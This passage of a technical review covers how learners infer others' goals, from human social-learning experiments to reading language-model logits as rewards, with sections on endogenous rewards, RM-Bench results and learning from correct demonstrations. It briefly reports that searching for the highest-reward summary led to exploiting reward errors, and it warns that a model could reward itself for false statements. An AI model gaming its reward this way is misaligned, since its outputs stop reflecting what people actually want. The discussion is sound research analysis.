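The number α sets how strongly each observed choice counts. If Q(d) is 0.5 and α is 0.2, the value rises to 0.6 after one observation, 0.68 after two and 0.95 after ten. The update resembles a preference constraint, because the chosen option gains value regardless of why it was chosen. The competing explanations were that people merely lean toward the last choice they saw, or that they infer the other player's values by inverse reinforcement learning and keep those values separate from their own.

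In experiments with 24 and 44 people, value shaping fitted best when the other player, actually a computer, picked the better symbol 80 per cent of the time. It also fitted best in data from another 302 people. When the other player picked the better symbol only 20 per cent of the time, a model that ignored the other player fitted best.

Najar and colleagues explain the difference with an extended model in which imitation starts at zero, grows stronger when the other player picks the symbol the learner already favours, and weakens otherwise. This rule works whether the other player is incompetent or wants something else, but it discards useful evidence. With only two symbols, a player who is wrong 80 per cent of the time is as informative as one who is right 80 per cent of the time, since the learner could do the opposite.

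The two studies are compatible. Najar and colleagues gave both players the same payoffs, so the learner had no difference in objectives to account for. When Witt and colleagues simulated identical rewards with no similarity between neighbouring options, value shaping and social generalisation did about equally well. Value shaping did worse than social generalisation when the rewards differed.

### A difference in taste is not noise

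Discounting requires very little knowledge of the other person, but it treats a lasting difference in taste as random error. Suppose two people's rewards for a tile have a correlation of 0.6 and the same average, 50. If the learner sees the other person earn 90, the learner should expect 50 + 0.6 × 40 = 74, by the formula given earlier for partly correlated rewards. The noise formula also gives 74 if σ² is two-thirds of v. But if the learner sees that person earn 90 from the same tile ten times, the noise formula treats these as ten independent measurements and raises the expectation to 87.5. The learner should still expect 74, because the repeated observations add no new information.

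This probably matters little in a round of 14 clicks. It would matter more for a learner who sees a neighbour eat at the same restaurant every week, because after enough observations the learner would adopt the neighbour's taste.

Noise also cannot represent opposite tastes. More noise reduces another person's influence toward zero but never reverses it, so a learner who dislikes whatever another person likes could not use that person's favourites to learn what to avoid. Witt and colleagues leave open whether people can use such negative correlations.

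A single discount also applies equally to everything the other person does. If a competitor's drivers suddenly avoid a street because of roadworks, a learner that serves restaurants should give that evidence full weight, but it should give almost none if they avoid the street because it has no offices. The learner can separate the two cases by inferring the reasons for the drivers' choice.

But inference needs many choices from the same agent, suitable features and an accurate account of how that agent's goals lead to its actions. If the account is wrong, the learner can mistake a lack of skill for a preference, as with the cautious crane operator. ΨΦ-learning is partly protected because it does not use the demonstrators' preference vectors directly to make decisions, but errors in those vectors can still distort the features. Discounting is safer when the learner has only a handful of ratings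 from strangers, but it would waste most of the information in a long record of identifiable drivers.

### Deciding whom to watch

People can also use inferred goals to decide whether someone is worth watching. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, with a game in which players had to reach a treasure chest. A coloured barrier might block the way, and only one of several wizards had the amulet that opened it. Players lost 3 points per step for moving, 5 for asking a wizard, and 1 per step for watching another character. In three of the four experiments, the other characters might be heading for a different chest.

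For each goal the other character might have, the proposed model estimates how many points the player would use by watching and then acting. It then averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each goal is. Suppose each step of watching uses one point and searching alone would use 40. If the other character needs the amulet, six steps of watching will reveal the right wizard, and travel will use another 20 points. If it does not, two steps will make that clear, and the search will still use 40. When both goals are equally likely, watching first uses 0.5 × 26 + 0.5 × 42 = 34 points on average and is worthwhile. When there is only a 10 per cent chance that the character needs the amulet, the average is 40.4, and the player should search alone.

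Ying and colleagues recruited 321 people and set the model's parameters in advance. The model's predictions of how long people watched scored 0.89 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Versions that left out goals, costs or both scored 0.21 at most. People sometimes preferred to watch a novice instead of an expert, because the novice stood beside a wizard and the novice's next move would show whether that wizard had the amulet. However, people watched somewhat more than the model predicted.

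Ying and colleagues conclude that people treat others as planners, not merely as noisy sources of reward. That fits their game, where the amulet's location matters to players with different goals. Participants in Witt and colleagues' task had no such shared fact to learn from one another, only rewards that tended to be similar, so discounting may have been sensible.

A learner can also choose whom to follow without identifying anyone's goal. In *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) developed a program that observes other agents' actions but not their rewards. The program scores every agent, including itself. For each option, it multiplies its estimate of the probability that the option is best by a power of how often the agent picks it, and the agent's score is the sum of these products. The program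 follows the agent with the highest score, or relies on itself if its own score is highest.

Suppose there are two options, the learner thinks the first is best with probability 0.7, and the power is 2. An agent that picks the first option 90 per cent of the time scores 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.57. An agent that picks the second 90 per cent of the time scores 0.25, and the learner itself scores 0.37. The learner therefore follows the first agent. But if it had no experience and gave each option a probability of 0.5, both agents would score 0.41 and the learner only 0.25, so it might follow either. At the start, the method favours decisive agents regardless of their goals, and only the learner's own rewards can correct this.

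In simulations with ten options, Mirzaei and colleagues' program picked out the one useful agent from a group that also included three agents that always chose the learner's worst option and two that chose at random. Two older methods, which assume that others are generally helpful, did badly with this group. One of these methods learned faster than the program when the only other agent was an expert with the learner's goal, although adjusting the program's settings could close the gap.

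People also seem to use past results to learn whom to follow. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) report six experiments with 1,941 participants, in which people changed how they learned from others in response to the rewards they had experienced.

### Demonstrators whose goals or skills change

ΨΦ-learning gives each demonstrator a single preference vector, but a demonstrator's goal may change, as when a van driver delivers parcels all day and then drives home. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assumes that each step follows one of a limited number of reward functions. The method estimates those functions and uses the context to estimate the probability that each one was guiding the demonstrator at a given step. Someone must still choose the number of functions, and with too many, the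 method could treat every mistake as a separate goal.

A demonstrator's skill may also improve while its goal stays the same, as with the crane volunteer whose times fell after a discussion. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer the reward function of an agent that starts by choosing badly and gets better. They consider agents whose average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks toward zero, and agents whose behaviour approaches a Boltzmann-rational policy. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and prove that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

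## Language models: reading values from the next-word choices in human text

The methods in the previous section work best with a long record of choices by identifiable agents. Language models learn from a far longer record, human-written text, but that text comes from many writers with different aims and often doesn't identify them. Some researchers nevertheless argue that a model trained to predict this text already contains a reward function that explains the writers' choices.

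### Writing as a series of choices

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token to it, so outcomes are never random. For every possible next token a, the model computes a score l(s, a), called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(a | s) = exp(l(s, a)) / (sum of exp(l(s, b)) over all tokens b)

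Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that writers chose, so the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) classifies it as behavioural cloning.

The formula is the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1. If writers choose tokens with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, the logits can therefore serve as action values. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, developed this reading for language models. In its simplest form, it consists of two equations:

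V(s) = log(sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all tokens a)

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

There is no discounting. V is slightly higher than the best action value because this model, like Cao and colleagues' model of a noisy demonstrator, assigns value to variety itself.

Suppose the only possible next tokens are "yes", with a logit of 2, and "no", with a logit of 0. The model picks "yes" 88 per cent of the time, and the state has a value of log(7.39 + 1) ≈ 2.13. If "yes" leads to a state with a value of 1.5, the reward for choosing it is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

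Adding 3 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the reward for "yes" to 3.5. The reward for the token before it falls by 3, because that token now leads to a state worth 3 more. These changes cancel over the whole text, as in potential-based shaping. Training cannot determine the constant, because it compares only the model's probabilities with the text.

Rafailov and colleagues also show that any language model's logits are optimal action values for *some* reward function. Because every model can be read this way, the reading is weak evidence about what writers want. Even a model trained on random typing would have a reward function under which random typing is optimal. Kreindler and Jameson's flexible costs could explain any crane operator's behavior in the same way.

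Rafailov and colleagues studied *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of responses after people have marked the better one in each pair. People's aims enter through these judgements rather than through what they write. In one example, a post described a salary offer of 38,000, and the researchers changed the figure in a summary to 250,000. The error stood out in the trained model's token rewards, although the model had learned only from judgements of whole summaries.

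They also had the model search for the summary with the highest reward. Keeping five candidates at a time raised its win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent. With more candidates, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit errors in the reward.

### A reward function without preference labels

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to fine-tune language models on demonstrations. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracts a reward function from existing models without further training. The paper proves that the logits of a model trained to predict text solve a standard IRL problem, and calls the resulting reward *endogenous*.

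Adding up this reward over a complete response makes all the intermediate state values cancel:

total reward = log(probability of the response) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for any two responses to the same prompt, so the reward is always higher for the response that the model is more likely to write. A response therefore scores well if it resembles what writers usually write after such a prompt.

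To connect this score with quality, Li and colleagues assume that a true reward function exists and that the writers are Boltzmann-rational with respect to it. They acknowledge that this function cannot be recovered even with complete knowledge of the writers' behaviour, and instead prove two limits on error. Both depend on the response length H and on ε, the largest gap between the model's and the writers' log-probabilities for any token in any context.

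- When the recovered reward compares two responses, its probability of preferring one differs from the true probability by at most Hε/2, if the noise level is 1.
- After reinforcement learning with the recovered reward, the model's shortfall from the writers is at most proportional to Hε. For the original model, the corresponding limit is proportional to H²ε, because one bad token can lead to unfamiliar text and further bad tokens.

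For a response of 500 tokens, ε would have to be 0.0004 or less to keep the error in a comparison below 0.1. With ε = 0.01 the limit is 2.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Rare tokens make a small ε especially hard to achieve, since the training text contains little evidence about them. The second result compares only upper limits, so it does not guarantee that reinforcement learning will improve a particular model. Li and colleagues note that a second round would achieve nothing, because the new model is already optimal for its own reward.

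*LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the recovered reward is unique if one takes the smallest reward function that fits the data. This rule resembles Ng and Russell's preference for simple rewards. However, the writers' true reward function may not be the smallest one that fits.

### Benchmarks and what they measured

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, where a method must pick the better of two responses. They took the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, partly with preference data. The results therefore do not show how much a model learns about quality from text prediction alone. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, where random guessing would score 50.

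| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B, trained on preferences | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B, trained on preferences | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Asking the same Qwen model whether each response is good | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matched specially trained reward models without using any preference labels, which is a strong result. But its advantage came mainly from ordinary conversation, where it scored 84.7 per cent and the best trained model in the comparison scored 71.2. It scored only 56.7 per cent on mathematics and 53.2 on code, where an answer can look normal and still be wrong.

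The scores in these tests also differ from the reward in the theorems. Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, arguing that early tokens influence the rest of the response. In some tests the weight fell by 5 per cent with each token, so the first 60 tokens carried about 95 per cent of the total weight.

With unequal weights, the effects of adding a constant to the logits no longer cancel. If all the next-token logits after a particular opening token rise by 10, the opening token's reward falls by 10 and the next token's rises by 10. At weights of 1 and 0.95, the total falls by 0.5. A response that begins with that token can therefore drop below another in score, although the model's probabilities are the same. The theorems do not cover such scores, and the test results may depend partly on constants that the training text left undetermined.

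Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. In one example, the original model failed to solve a problem and drifted into irrelevant text and computer code, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning stops errors from building up. But Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model with an uninformative reward, so some of the gain may have come from the training procedure.

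*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that rewards computed from a model's token probabilities generalise worse than rewards from a separate output trained on the model's internal representations. The paper attributes this to the probability-based rewards' reliance on particular tokens. A good answer in unfamiliar wording could therefore score badly.

### Whose values the text contains

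Li and colleagues' theorems assume one reward function behind all the text. Suppose that 70 per cent of writers value "yes" at 2 and "no" at 0, and the other 30 per cent have the opposite values. Each group picks its favourite 88 per cent of the time, so "yes" appears in 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 65 per cent of the text. A model that matches this frequency gives "yes" a logit 0.63 higher than "no". Every writer has a stronger preference than this, and the average preference for "yes" is also higher, at 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8.

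The mixture changes as the text continues. About 95 per cent of the people who wrote "yes" belong to the larger group, so the model's values for the following tokens reflect almost only that group's aims. ΨΦ-learning avoids this mixing by fitting separate preferences to each agent, but it requires each choice to be labelled with the agent that made it.

Prompts can shift the mixture deliberately. Li and colleagues gave a model one of four descriptions of a field and tested whether its reward picked the responses preferred in each field:

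| Field in the prompt | Academic preferences | Business preferences | Literature and art preferences | Entertainment preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 77% | 67% | 57% | 53% |
| Business | 65% | 69% | 51% | 51% |
| Literature and art | 32% | 33% | 63% | 36% |
| Entertainment | 30% | 39% | 39% | 72% |

Each prompt worked best for its own field. With the entertainment prompt, the reward was higher for the academic favourite only 30 per cent of the time, far below chance. The same model can therefore rank the same two responses in opposite orders under different prompts, and whoever writes the prompt decides which ranking the learner receives.

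An engineer who uses such a reward to train an assistant assumes congruent objectives, meaning that the writers' mixture of aims, or the part of it that the prompt selects, ranks responses as the assistant should. Reinforcement learning makes any mismatch more serious. In the example with "yes" and "no", the reward for a one-word answer is highest for the more probable word, so a model that simply maximises it will always answer "yes", even though the probability of "yes" was only 65 per cent. Li and colleagues reduce this effect in their experiment with a small penalty for departing from the original model. They also warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful statements that fit its learned patterns, and they suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

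Other models can also supply the reward. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) rewards a model for writing tokens to which a second model assigns high probability. The first model then acquires whatever mixture of aims shaped the second.

There is still a good case for learning values from text. Most writers try to be coherent and relevant, and an assistant should usually do the same. Text is also plentiful and covers nearly every subject, whereas human preference labels are expensive. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the assumptions behind the endogenous reward. Ordinary web text often doesn't meet that condition, but an engineer can select text that comes closer.

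*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies this approach to *supervised fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on example answers. It shows that this training also amounts to a form of IRL, then uses the resulting token rewards for reinforcement learning. The method does not discount later tokens, so it avoids the problem of unequal weights. Congruence is much more plausible if the people who choose the examples know what the assistant is for, because they then resemble the teacher who deliberately chooses on the learner's behalf.

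However, careful selection cannot correct how the reward treats alternatives. Suppose half of the selected answers to a question are "yes", and the other half express "no" in ten equally common wordings. Each wording of "no" has a probability of 5 per cent, so its reward is log(10) = 2.3 lower than that of "yes", although the two opinions are equally common. If the examples contain only one of two equally good proofs, the model learns that the other is worse, even though the people who selected the examples may have meant only that the included proof was correct.

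### Learning from answers that are merely correct

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from this weaker interpretation. A mathematics problem may have millions of valid solutions, counting differences in wording, but a learner needs to produce only one. Joshi and colleagues treat a whole answer as a single action. The learner sees one good answer to each question, but never sees a reward or a list of the other good answers.

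A common approach assumes that the demonstrator's policy, or way of choosing answers, belongs to a limited set. The learner picks the policy in that set that makes the observed answers most probable, which is called *maximum likelihood*. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the *reward function*, the standard for what counts as a good answer, belongs to a known, finite set called the reward class. They allow the demonstrator to choose among good answers in any way.

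This assumption is weaker when the demonstrator is optimal. If every answer to every question is correct, the learner can answer perfectly without any examples, even though it can never learn to predict which answers the demonstrator would choose for unseen questions.

Maximum likelihood can fail under this assumption. Suppose there are 20 possible answers and two candidate standards. The true standard accepts 11 answers, the false one accepts 10, and they share one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. If the learner assumes that demonstrators pick evenly among good answers, that answer has a probability of 1/10 under the false standard and 1/11 under the true one. The learner therefore chooses the false standard however many examples it sees. When it then picks evenly among the 10 answers that standard accepts, it is right only 10 per cent of the time, whereas repeating the demonstrator's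 answer would be right every time.

### Voting among possible standards

Joshi and colleagues' learner gives every standard in the class a weight of 1. For each question it does the following:

1. It gives the answer with the most support, counting the weights of all the standards that accept it.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer and sets the weight of every standard that rejects that answer to zero.
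3. It doubles the weight of every standard that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects its own.

For example, a question asks how long a marathon is, and there are four standards, which may differ on other questions:

| Standard | Accepts "42 km" | Accepts "26 miles" | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| B | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| C | no | yes | 1 | 2 |
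| D | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

The learner answers "42 km", which has a weight of 3 behind it, and the demonstrator answers "26 miles". The learner was right if D is the true standard and wrong if C is. It never finds out which standard is true, but it can still update the weights.

The total weight never increases, because the learner's answer always has at least as much support as the demonstrator's. In the example, the total falls from 4 to 3. The true standard's weight never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake, so after M mistakes it is 2^M. This cannot exceed the initial total, so M is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of standards. With 1,024 standards, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes. Without step 3, it could make more than 500 on some problems.

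Joshi and colleagues run the procedure once over a fixed set of m examples and save the rule the learner uses at each step. The final learner answers each new question with one of the saved rules, chosen at random. If the demonstrations are optimal, its expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to log|R|/m, where |R| is the number of standards, and does not depend on the number of possible answers.

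A learner needs fewer examples if it may give several answers and only the best one counts. With three answers per question and 1,024 standards, the limit on mistakes falls from 10 to 5. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) also studies this setting, including a stricter test in which one policy must compete with the demonstrator under every reward function in the class.

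These results do not show that current fine-tuning methods fail, because the counterexamples concern particular sets of policies and a large language model may generalise better than they suggest. Joshi and colleagues did not test their learner on a language model. A direct implementation must store a weight for every standard, and the number of standards grows exponentially with the number of parameters that define them.

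### Different wording and different aims

Joshi and colleagues' guarantee allows writers to give different answers, as long as each is correct by the learner's standard. One person can write "42 km" and another "26 miles", and the demonstrators can even change how they choose from one question to the next. But if the learner should be accurate and some writers consider a false answer good because it is amusing, their examples conflict with the learner's standard. In the version with doubling, one such example permanently sets the weight of that standard to zero.

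A softer version reduces weights gradually and allows for imperfect demonstrations. It guarantees that, given enough examples, the learner does nearly as well as the demonstrators under every reward function in the class that puts their average shortfall at Δ or less. If the learner's true reward function is in the class, Δ can therefore measure how far the demonstrations depart from the learner's objective, whether through mistakes or different aims. The guarantee is still relative to the demonstrators, not to the best possible answers. If the demonstrators give amusing but false answers that score only 0.6 by the learner's standard, the learner may score only about 0.6 too.

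Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, later extended the vote to infinite reward classes, such as weighted sums of features with real-valued weights. The learner compares reward functions only by how much worse each answer is than the best one available, so adding a constant to every answer's reward for the same question makes no difference. This avoids the ambiguity that affects logits. For d weights of limited size, the total loss stays below a limit proportional to d, no matter how many questions follow, but the vote can take a great deal of computation.

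Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, found infinite classes for which demonstrations are not enough. In their example, every question has three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3. In one case, 1 is always correct, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the question. In the other, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. If the demonstrator never answers 1, the learner cannot tell which case holds. It then cannot safely answer 1, which may always be wrong, or choose between 2 and 3 on new questions, since only one of them may be correct. But if the learner can propose 1 once and find out whether it is correct, it can answer every later question correctly.
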